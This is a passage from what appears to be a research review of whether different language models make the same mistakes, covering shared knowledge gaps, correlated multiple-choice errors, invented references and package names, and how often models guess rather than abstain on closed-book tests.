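However, these were failures to give a complete answer. A model that gives only Mother Teresa's usual date of birth fails by this standard, even though it knows the fact most people would want. For every question, at least one of the 32 models gave a correct account.

Models that share failures can still know different things. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) tested small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on closed-book TriviaQA questions. Choosing the best of their three answers to each question closed half the gap between the combined small models and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. There would have been no gain if the three models had always failed on the same questions. Some of the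 gain may be luck from having three attempts. The method is also impractical because it requires knowing which answer is best.

Some gaps that models appear to share are marking errors. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examines 124 questions that all eight of its models failed, each of which required several facts.

| Reason for failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 64 |
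| Dates and quantities | 32 |
| Answer in a different format from the key | 18 |
| Right kind of entity, but the wrong one | 10 |

The paper describes the obscure facts as absent from the models' training data, though the models may only have failed to recall them. The shared failures also include 18 format errors (15%), such as mismatches between "NBC" and "National Broadcasting Company", though some of those answers were probably right.

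Faulty answer keys can raise the correlation between models' failures almost as much as rarity does. Suppose 10% of questions have faulty keys that make two models both fail, and the models fail independently on 60% of the rest. The correlation is then 0.06, compared with the 0.09 from BLOOM's curve. Anyone measuring joint failures on PopQA would first need to deal with the valid answers that its key omits.

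### Encyclopedias written from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 write encyclopedias without looking anything up, letting the models choose the subjects instead of giving them fixed questions. Each model began with an article on Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who led wartime research. It then wrote articles on the subjects linked from that one, such as the Second World War, and continued with the links in those articles. Software removed links to generic terms, such as "engineer", and merged different names for the same subject. The researchers compared roughly the first 120,000 subjects from each model.

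Only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, which is 7.3% of the subjects that appeared in at least one, but 17% of each model's own list. These figures imply that about 40,000 more subjects appeared in exactly two encyclopedias and nearly 80% appeared in only one. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models genuinely differ in what they know.

A model can know about a subject without ever writing an article on it, so a missing article doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. A model reaches a subject only if an earlier article links to it, so a small difference in the first few articles can lead to very different subjects later. The limit of 120,000 also cuts off subjects that a model would have reached eventually.

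Runs of the same model can differ almost as much as runs of different models. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) used a similar method but collected short factual statements instead of articles. GPT-4.1-mini listed what it knew about ancient Babylon ten times, from the same starting point and at temperature zero. The names in two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.27 between runs that used different models.

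Most of the disagreement therefore appeared even when the model, and so its knowledge, stayed the same. The small additional difference between models may not reflect knowledge either. GPT-4.1-mini produced about 1,670 names per run and Llama 3.3 produced 737, so these two could not have had a similarity above 0.44 even if every name on Llama's list had also been on the other. (On the other hand, the 0.27 seems to include some pairs of runs by the same model, which would make the models look slightly more alike.)

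LLMpedia's figure is for three models, so it is better compared with three runs than with two. When Giordano and Razniewski took three runs of GPT-4.1-mini at a time, an average of 641 names appeared in all three. Together with the similarity of 0.33 between pairs, this implies that three runs of one model share only about 20% of all the names they produce. The baseline for LLMpedia's 7.3% is therefore far below 100%, and it may well be below 20%, because a general encyclopedia has far more possible paths than one about Babylon. The three models in LLMpedia may still differ in what they know, but the overlap in subjects can't show by how much.

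Some of the omissions in Giordano and Razniewski's study were clearly not gaps in knowledge. One run of GPT-4.1-mini listed Yahweh, the god of the Hebrew Bible, and the next did not, because it never produced the entry that had led to him. Other mismatches came from wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", which their comparison treats as different names. When they compared names by meaning instead, an average of 58% of the names in one run had a close match in another run of the same model, compared with 50% for runs of different models.

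Lists of subjects are least reliable for rare entities. In the Babylon runs, the similarity between lists was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the entities found in Wikidata and 0.22 for names not found there, some of which may be spelling variants or inventions. Because a single model often lists an obscure name in one run and omits it in the next, the name's absence from another model's list is very weak evidence that the other model doesn't know it.

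A model can also write about a subject without knowing much that is true about it. Saeed and Razniewski broke samples of the articles into individual claims and had another model check them against Wikipedia. Among subjects that Wikipedia covers, the check confirmed 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects in all three encyclopedias and 78.6% of its claims about the rest. For Llama, the figures were 79.1% and 64.5%. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted most of the remaining claims.

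The LLMpedia paper treats this as a limit of the evidence and suggests that the models know more than the check can confirm. A later companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), is more cautious, acknowledging that the unconfirmed claims could be either knowledge of rare things or plausible hallucinations. A fairer comparison would ask all three models the same questions about subjects that only one of them had listed, and check their answers against reliable sources.

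## Whether models choose the same wrong answer in multiple-choice tests

Much of the evidence on how often two models give the same wrong answer comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which uses multiple-choice tests. Wrong answers are easy to compare in this format because each is one of a few listed options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option far more often than they would have by choosing at random.

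### Agreement on two leaderboards

The researchers took existing answers from two public leaderboards that test many models on the same questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, including many variants that individuals made by training a developer's model further. Stanford's HELM also includes proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and calculated the share on which both chose the same option. Right answers don't count, so two models don't score highly just because both are accurate.

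| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

A question with $k$ options has $k-1$ wrong ones, so two models that each pick a wrong option at random pick the same one with probability $1/(k-1)$. The 12.7% figure is the average of this probability over the Hugging Face questions.

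Some pairs of models almost always chose the same option when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and chose the same option on 99.87% of those. They differed on about four of some 3,000 questions, which is hard to explain unless the models are closely related, though the researchers knew of no public statement that they are.

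The study also reports two other averages, from which one can work out how far a user could trust agreement. Let $A$ be the share of all questions on which two models agree, and $g$ the share on which they agree when at least one is wrong. The share of questions on which at least one is wrong is then

$$E = \frac{1-A}{1-g}$$

A typical pair of HELM models from different companies gives the same answer on 69% of questions ($A$). At least one of the two is wrong on about 41% of questions ($E$), and they give the same wrong answer on 24% of those ($g$). Both are therefore right on 59% of all questions and share a wrong answer on 10%. When they agree, their answer is right about 86% of the time, compared with 92% if they chose their wrong options at random. For a typical Hugging Face pair, the shared answer is right only 67% of the time, compared with 86% under random choice.

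The researchers saw the same problem when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

### Which pairs agree most

To find out what goes with agreement, the researchers fitted a regression to all the pairs. For HELM, it is

$$\text{agreement} = 0.602 + 0.022\,C + 0.055\,z_1 + 0.054\,z_2 + 0.026\,z_1 z_2$$

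where $C$ is 1 if the same company made both models and 0 otherwise, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. The formula gives 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average, and 52% for two that are each one below.

On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. The researchers could not test architecture on HELM because many developers don't disclose it. Models of similar size also agreed more. Accuracy mattered less than on HELM. For two models that share neither company nor architecture, the formula gives about 45% agreement if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, 39% if both are one below, and 38% if one is above and the other below. Some of the apparent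 effect of high accuracy on Hugging Face therefore comes from the two models being similarly accurate.

The study's margins of error are probably too small, because the study treats the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent observations even though each model appears in 348 of them. This matters most for small effects, such as the 2.2 points associated with a shared company on HELM.

The researchers conclude that models may be converging in their errors as they improve. Faulty answer keys could produce some of the same pattern. If 3% of questions had the wrong option marked as correct, and good models chose the option that is really right, those questions would account for 6% of the errors of a model that scores 50%, but 30% of the errors of one that scores 90%. Two strong models would then seem to share many mistakes on questions they had both answered correctly. The researchers mention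 another possibility, that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and so attract the more accurate models.

### Attractive wrong options

The chance levels are correct only if models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. If some wrong options are more popular than others, models match more often even when they choose independently. For example, if the three wrong options on a four-option question draw 75%, 15% and 10% of the wrong answers, two independent models that both answer wrongly will match about 60% of the time, the same as the HELM average. On a ten-option question, the match rate reaches the Hugging Face average if one wrong option draws 64% of the wrong answers, even if the others share the rest equally.

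Some wrong options are tempting because of the question itself, so agreement between models on a wrong answer does not by itself show that they learned the same error from the same text. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares the wrong options that students and language models chose in reading comprehension tests. The students' most popular wrong option was also the models' most popular on 53.9% of questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance.

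Models can also choose the same wrong answer because they favour the same letter, regardless of the option's content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference among answer letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters. The pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain agreement across hundreds of models. But Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that option position accounted for part of the consistency of models' answers on a science exam.

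Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed the same two leaderboards again, allowing for how tempting each option is. (Garg also worked on the original study.) They treated each option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the correct option or by not choosing a wrong one. The probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i)$$

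where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $a_i$ is how strongly ability affects the item, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A wrong option that many models choose gets a low $d_i$. The researchers then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than these probabilities predict.

When every item had the same $d_i$, the models' results were strongly correlated. When $d_i$ could vary to allow for differences between items, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some on HELM became slightly negative. These correlations cover right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't show what share of the 60% is due to tempting options.

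The correction can also remove too much, because it estimates item difficulty from the same models whose agreement it is meant to explain. If every model in a sample has learned the same error, the method attributes it to a tempting option instead of a connection between the models. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The correlations between them nearly vanished, then reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the question. In the Hugging Face data, some structure remained, and it followed the models' origins, such as a shared contributor or model family.

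Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, partly avoid this problem by leaving the pair under test out of the estimate. They ran 38 models five times on each of ten benchmarks. Among the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They expected this share to be $J_0\bar{h}$, where $J_0$ is the overlap between two models' errors if the errors are unrelated, as in the HalluScore calculation, and $\bar{h}$ is the chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. They divided the excess of the measured share over the expected share by the largest possible excess. The result averaged 0.17 for pairs whose free-form writing shared the most patterns, as measured with a compression program, and 0.09 for pairs whose writing shared the fewest.

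In practice, two models' errors are usually related. Suppose each model is wrong on 40% of questions, both are wrong on 25% instead of the 16% expected by chance, and $\bar{h}$ is 0.5. Suppose also that, when both are wrong, they match no more often than other pairs do. The expected share is then 12.5% and the actual share is 22.7%, which gives a score of 0.12, in the middle of the reported range. Shared difficulty alone could therefore produce scores of this size, though it doesn't obviously explain why models that write alike score higher.

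### Exam questions and rare entities

The questions in these tests are not about obscure people or places. HELM's questions cover 57 academic and professional subjects, including abstract algebra, astronomy, jurisprudence and US foreign policy. The Hugging Face questions come from a harder successor to that test, with more emphasis on reasoning. A model can miss such a question through a calculation error, even if it has encoded every fact involved. Neither study grouped the questions by the number of relevant documents, so their results can't show whether models agree on wrong answers more or less often as facts become rarer.

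The test format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A model that has not encoded Orla Venning's birthplace could name any of hundreds of towns on a closed-book question, but if the test offers Ludlow, Hereford, Bristol and Swansea, there are only three wrong answers to choose from. For birthdays, the chance that two random wrong answers match rises from 1 in 364 to 1 in 3 when the question lists four dates. Multiple choice can also hide a match. If two models would both have answered "London" from memory, a test that doesn't list London will miss it.

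These tests also don't let a model abstain. HELM instructs models to choose an option, and for Hugging Face the researchers counted the option the model ranked first as its answer. Some of the matching errors may therefore be guesses on questions where a chatbot would have answered "I don't know." For all these reasons, the 60% and 42.3% figures don't estimate how often models would give the same wrong answer about a rare entity.

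### Questions about invented concepts

In an earlier experiment, *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, so models should have nothing to recall when answering. GPT-4o, for example, asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. The model that wrote each question marked one of its four options as correct. Other models, and the same model in a new session, then answered the question with the options shuffled.

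In each of 17 college subjects, each model wrote 20 questions directly and another 20 based on a paragraph it had first made up about a concept. The models answering the questions did not see these paragraphs. Excluding refusals, they chose the option marked as correct on 54% of the direct questions and 86% of the paragraph-based questions, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

Zhou and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

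- **Clues in the wording.** Three researchers answered 340 questions by hand and found some clues. For example, a question about reducing the strength of correlations in entangled systems had "Quantum entanglement dampening" as an option. They still scored much lower than the models, though they were not experts in all 17 subjects.
- **Length.** In the questions based on a paragraph, most models made the marked option the longest more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would still fall well short of 86%. In the direct questions, length was only a slight clue.
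- **Predictable text.** Four open models calculated how probable each option was as an answer to the question alone. Choosing the most probable one matched the marked option on only 32% to 34% of the direct questions.
- **Position.** Shuffling the options prevents a model from succeeding by favouring the letter that the question's author favours. In the original order, scores rose by up to 10 points, mainly when the same model wrote and answered the question.

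None of these clues is enough alone, but Zhou and colleagues tested them separately, and a model could combine several. Models may also be able to answer some questions partly from real knowledge. For example, one published sample asks about quantum tunnelling, a real phenomenon.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from the pretraining corpus. Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance, while the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did as well as their chat versions. So neither size nor chatbot training seems to be the cause. But this comparison doesn't rule out that the older models are bad at multiple-choice questions in general.

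The scores measure how often a model agrees with the model that wrote the question, so they only set a minimum for how often two answering models agree with each other. If two models each choose the marked option on 86% of the same questions, they must agree on at least 72% of them, but if each chooses it on 54%, the minimum is only 8%. The experiment makes it plausible that models guess in similar ways when they have nothing to recall. However, all 13 models are now old, and models are much more likely to agree when choosing among four given options than when producing a name from memory.

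### Answers by association

When a question has no listed options, models could still give the same wrong answer if they all rely on common associations with its words. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a question about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals.

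The researchers measured how strongly two names or phrases are associated as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both divided by the number that mention at least one (their Jaccard similarity).

| Words in the question | Association for Computing Machinery (the model's answer) | American Academy of Arts and Sciences (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

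The phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong society as with the right one. Adve's name is also more strongly associated with the wrong society, though values this small probably depend on a handful of articles. Wang and colleagues think the model very likely saw the correct fact in training, because Adve has a Wikipedia page. If so, the model failed to recall the fact and followed the more common association instead.

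One example can't show that the association caused the error, but a controlled experiment by the same researchers supports that explanation. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on short biographies of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace with probability $\rho$; otherwise the attribute was random. As $\rho$ rose, the models became more likely to give people absent from the training text the attribute that went with their surname, and models also trained to answer "I don't know" about unknown people gave that answer less often. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

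Suppose two models have learned the same association, and both always answer with it when they cannot recall the fact about a person. If neither can recall the fact, they will give the same wrong answer about everyone who doesn't fit the pattern, such as Adve. That is roughly a share $1-\rho$ of people, or about 10% when $\rho$ is 0.9 and about half when it is 0.5. Models are more likely to fall back on a strong association, but less likely to be wrong when they do.

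Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA. The more strongly a model's answer was associated with the words of the question, the higher the model rated its confidence and the more often it repeated the answer over ten attempts. They take this as evidence that association produces confident errors. However, they analyzed correct and wrong answers together, so correct answers may account for some of the increase.

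The example of Adve comes from one unnamed model, so it is still only a hypothesis that several models would make the same error. The hypothesis is plausible because so many documents link computer scientists to their main professional society that any large web corpus should contain the association, whereas few documents mention Adve's election to the Academy. If the hypothesis is right, models should often give the same wrong answer when a question contains a strong but misleading association, and rarely when it contains none, as with a question about a birthday. Wang and colleagues already had four models' answers to the same questions but analysed each model separately. Comparing the wrong answers across models would test this directly.

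## Whether invented references and package names coincide

Models also give wrong answers in their own words when they list scholarly references or write code that calls software libraries. Both tasks are suitable for comparing models because a program can flag invented papers and libraries by checking public databases, which record most of the real ones. Different models invent the same library names fairly often but seldom the same references.

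### References that several models name

The most direct evidence on references comes from an audit of ten commercial models, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researcher asked each model three times for papers on each of about 100 topics in structural engineering, AI, biomedicine and climate science. Each request was for at least eight papers, and the models were told to cite only ones they were confident existed. Software then looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases.

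Overall, 41.7% of references had no match, with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a looser threshold for matching titles, the overall rate falls to 17.4%, so many of the "fabricated" references are probably garbled versions of real ones.

All ten models fabricated references more often when asked for recent advances than when asked for the most influential papers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The published rates for the two wordings, 74.1% and 55.0%, don't fit the rates for individual models. The overall rate should lie between those two figures, but it is 41.7%. The two sets of rates may use different denominators.

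The researcher then grouped the distinct titles by how many models had named them:

| Models that named the title | Share of titles that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three | 91.8% |
| Four | 92.1% |
| Five or more | 97% |

For all titles named by at least three models, the share is 95.6%. The audit presents this as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model, but the baseline is the 16.5% for titles that only one model named. Someone who relied on a single model would also receive the well-known works that other models name. Across all ten models, 58.3% of references were real, which makes the improvement about 1.6-fold. For GPT-5-mini, which was right 88.6% of the time, it is less than 1.1-fold. (Even these comparisons are rough, since the overall rates count a work each time a model names it and the 95.6% counts each title once.)

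Asking one model again identifies real titles almost as well as asking a second model. Titles that a model gave in at least two of its three attempts were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Much of the benefit of agreement between models may therefore come from separating titles that a model reliably recalls from titles it makes up on the spot.

### Why invented references seldom match

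A larger experiment shows the same contrast within individual models. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science, in blocks of 10, 20 or 30. About half of the 331,809 usable references had no match. For each model and type of request, the researchers measured how often titles recurred across repeated runs:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct titles}}{\text{all references}}$$

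A score of 0 means the model never repeated a title. Average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.58 for real references and from 0.01 to 0.23 for invented ones. GPT-5 gives the fairest comparison because about half of its references were invented, so both groups had a similar number of chances to repeat. It scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones.

Xu and colleagues do not give the overlap between different models' invented titles, but a model's tendency to repeat itself puts a limit on it. Suppose two models invent title $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. If each invents one title, the chance that the titles match is the left side of the following inequality:

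$$\sum_i p_i q_i \leq \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 \, \sum_i q_i^2}$$

The two sums on the right are the chances that each model would give the same answer on a second attempt. Two models that rarely repeat their own inventions therefore can't often produce each other's.

However, counting distinct titles can hide a shared mistake, because two models that garble the same real title in different ways appear to have given different answers. False references do sometimes have a common source. Xu and colleagues also checked the references in 56,381 published conference papers and found the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix in 16 of them. They traced it to the website OpenReview, whose citation button returns the wrong title. Different models trained on many papers that copied this mistake could all learn the wrong title, much as they learn correct ones.

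The benefit of agreement also depends on each model producing its references separately. In the same study, the 13 models did badly when they instead judged references supplied to them. Half of the 100 references were invalid, and the models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than chance.

### Obscure papers rarely pass the filter

Agreement between three models is good evidence that a paper exists, but the papers they agree on are mostly famous. In the ten-model audit, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with the audit's figure of 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. These medians include references that only one model named, so the works that several models agreed on were probably even better known. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the real titles that came up most often included standard works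 such as the papers that introduced U-Net, an image-analysis method, and NeRF, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

Part of this comes from the requests. Half of the audit's prompts asked for the most important and influential papers, so a model that could have cited an obscure paper may have left it out because of the instruction. The prompts' wording can also cause repetition. A few of the most repeated titles in *GHOSTCITE* belong to recent, specialised papers on subjects such as traffic routing in satellite networks. The prompts contained example papers, and some models may have copied them.

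Agreement between models helps little with obscure papers, as a calculation with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose each of ten models independently lists a famous paper with a probability of 50% and an obscure one with a probability of 2%. If one model lists the famous paper, the chance that at least two of the other nine also list it is 98%. For the obscure paper, the chance is 1.3%. The filter would therefore accept the famous paper and almost always reject the obscure one, even though both are real.

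About one in six of the titles that only one model named was real, so rejecting all such titles discards real papers along with invented ones. This filter is therefore least useful to someone looking for little-known work, who would do better to search for each title in a database.

### Library names that several models invent

Programmers publish reusable code as packages in public registries, under unique names. If a model's code calls a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it. A name that several models invent is especially useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach the users of all of them.

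In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied this problem in the programming language Rust, where packages are called crates. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, 2,794 programming tasks each. The resulting code contained 48,494 references to crates, and the researchers' software flagged 22% of them as nonexistent.

They sorted the flagged names into two groups, one of which is for modules. In Rust, a module is a named section inside a crate. The standard library, for example, has a module called "thread" for running several tasks at once. Code that treats "thread" as a separate crate is using a real name for a crate that doesn't exist. The module group therefore consists mostly of real names in the wrong role, and outright inventions belong in the other group.

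The researchers compared the models' lists of flagged names using Jaccard similarity, as Alansari and Luqman did for HalluScore. For example, the lists {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share two of their four distinct names, so their similarity is 0.5.

| | Modules used as crates | Other flagged names |
|---|---|---|
| Share given by at least two models | 55.05% | 25.42% |
| Share given by one model | 44.95% | 74.58% |
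| Average Jaccard similarity between two models | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Highest Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.21 |

For two lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.44 means that 61% of the names on each list are also on the other. A similarity of 0.16 means that 28% are.

Some of this overlap is probably a counting error. The ten most frequently flagged names include "trefcell" and "tu32", which look like the standard Rust names "RefCell" and "u32" with a stray "t" in front. The software that read the code most likely added the "t", and its mistakes would appear in every model's list. The count could also include valid code. A Rust program that has imported the standard "thread" module can refer to it as "thread", and software that missed the import would flag that line. The second group may have similar problems, since one of its examples is "myenum", a name a programmer might give to a type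 defined in the same file.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their software may mistake other identifiers for crates, but they don't estimate how often. Such mistakes can have a large effect in other languages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the rate of invented packages in Python was 24.7% when counting standard-library names as real, and 32.3% otherwise.

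Zheng and colleagues suggest that models share the module mistakes because their pretraining data is incomplete. This is a conjecture, since they did not examine any training data, and it fits the examples poorly, because a name like "thread" must appear in a great deal of Rust code. They also suggest that models carry over habits from Python, which uses much the same syntax to import modules and packages. This seems more plausible, and it would mean that the models share a misapplied rule more than a missing fact.

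### Names that five models share

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used stricter checks and also found considerable overlap. Churilov gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each in Python and JavaScript, and looked up the package names in the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The average Jaccard similarity between two models' lists of invented names was 0.22, and the highest was 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same developer, had one of the lowest, at 0.18.

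All five models invented the same 104 of the 2,282 names (4.6%), but these names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions (42%). Counting distinct names makes the overlap look small because a name that appears once gets as much weight as one that appears a hundred times. The same caution applies to Spracklen and colleagues' earlier finding, which Churilov cites, that 81% of distinct invented names came from only one of 16 models.

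Counting errors inflated the overlap here too. An earlier version of the study listed 26 more Python names as inventions shared by all five models, but they came from correct import statements. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one in the registry. The image library Pillow, for example, is imported as "PIL". Models that know the right import name all use it, so a program that mistakes it for an invention will count it as one those models share.

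The studies by Churilov and by Zheng and colleagues pool each model's names over thousands of tasks, so even accurate counts of shared names would not measure same-answer errors. Two models can share a name without ever giving it in response to the same request. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of inventing a certain name on each of 100 suitable tasks. Each model then has a 63% chance of inventing it at least once. If their inventions are independent, there is a 40% chance that the name ends up on both lists, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both models invent it on any given task.

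### The number of plausible answers

The difference between references and packages may arise because a package name has far fewer plausible forms than a reference, but neither the citation audit nor the package studies tested this explanation. A programmer guessing the name of a Python package that reads a certain file format might try the format's name with "py" in front, or with "parser" or "reader" after it, and soon run out of ideas. If two models each pick at random from the same ten names, they match one time in ten. An invented six-word title with three plausible choices for each word could take $3^6$, or 729, forms, even before the model chooses authors and a year.

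Guesses are rarely equally likely, but the same reasoning applies to an effective number of answers:

$$K = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$K$ is 10 when ten answers are equally likely and close to 1 when one answer dominates. Two models with the same answer probabilities have a $1/K$ chance of matching. Matches are frequent in multiple-choice tests partly because $K$ is small.

The available figures are consistent with this. If the citation audit had no more titles named by several models than titles named by only one, the match rates above imply that at most 13% of the distinct unmatched titles came from more than one model. The corresponding shares in the Rust study are 25% for other flagged names and 55% for modules, which come from a limited list of real names. The audit compared ten models and the Rust study six, which should have produced more overlap in the audit. But the Rust study pooled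 many more tasks, and its counting errors probably raised its figures.

If the interpretation is right, disagreement between models should be a more useful warning for questions about the title of an obscure painting than for questions about the painter's nationality or city.

Shared training text could also explain the overlap in package names. Churilov suggests that tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which several models then learn. He also suggests that models extend a naming convention too far, which is closer to the idea that a name has only a few plausible forms. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a real package name by one character, and these account for 58% of the mentions. Models could be reproducing the real names incorrectly, but they could equally have learned typos from the training text.

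Researchers could separate these explanations by asking several models about the same obscure papers and varying only what the models have to supply, such as the field, the year, the first author's surname or the full title. Asking each model repeatedly would give an estimate of $K$ for each kind of question. If the number of plausible answers matters most, wrong answers should match less often as $K$ rises. If shared text matters as well, models trained on more similar text should match more often than others at the same $K$. For models with public training data, researchers could also search that data for the wrong names the models share.

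## How often current models guess when they do not know

Two models can give the same wrong answer only if both answer the question, so how often a model abstains limits how many errors it can share with another. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, measures how often dozens of current models abstain. On this test, models with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they guess.

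### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the benchmark that launched in November 2025, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official documentation. It then rewrote or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source. For example, it changed a question about a court case on remoteness of damage in contract law to specify one that the Privy Council decided in 2020, because many cases deal with that subject.

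The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. The paper doesn't explain how they used the results. If they favoured questions that models got wrong over questions that models declined to answer, this would have raised the measured rate of guessing.

The instructions tell each model to give only the answer, and to say if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model then marks the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model names two possible answers but says it doesn't know, the response counts as not attempted, even if one of the answers is right. The wrong answers are therefore confident in the sense that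 they express no doubt, although a model told to give only the answer has little room to express mild doubt.

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the percentages of questions with correct, partially correct and incorrect answers and with abstentions. Then accuracy is $c$, and

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = c - i$$

The hallucination rate here is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, whereas the rate in *Head-to-Tail* is a share of all questions. The example below compares two invented models that give no partially correct answers.

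| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 80% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 4% | 32% |
| Net score | 56 | 28 |
| Wrong answers, share of answers given | 6% | 35% |

People often misread the rate. For instance, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as a share of all answers. That would mean the guessing model is wrong 80% of the time, when it is wrong about a third of the time.

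The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and abstains on 20%, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If a new version correctly answers half the questions on which the old one abstained, and nothing else changes, its accuracy rises to 70% but its hallucination rate also rises, to 67%. Hallucination rates are therefore safest to compare between models of similar accuracy.

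### The launch results

In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were the only three of the 36 models with a net score above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues with one from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last column is calculated from the other two.

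| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 10% more of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had far lower accuracy than either, but a better net score than GPT-5 because it abstained so often. Among open models, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but Jackson and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

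OpenAI found a similar contrast between two of its own models on SimpleQA in 2025. According to IBM, o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined to answer more often and made fewer mistakes.

### Differences between models with similar accuracy

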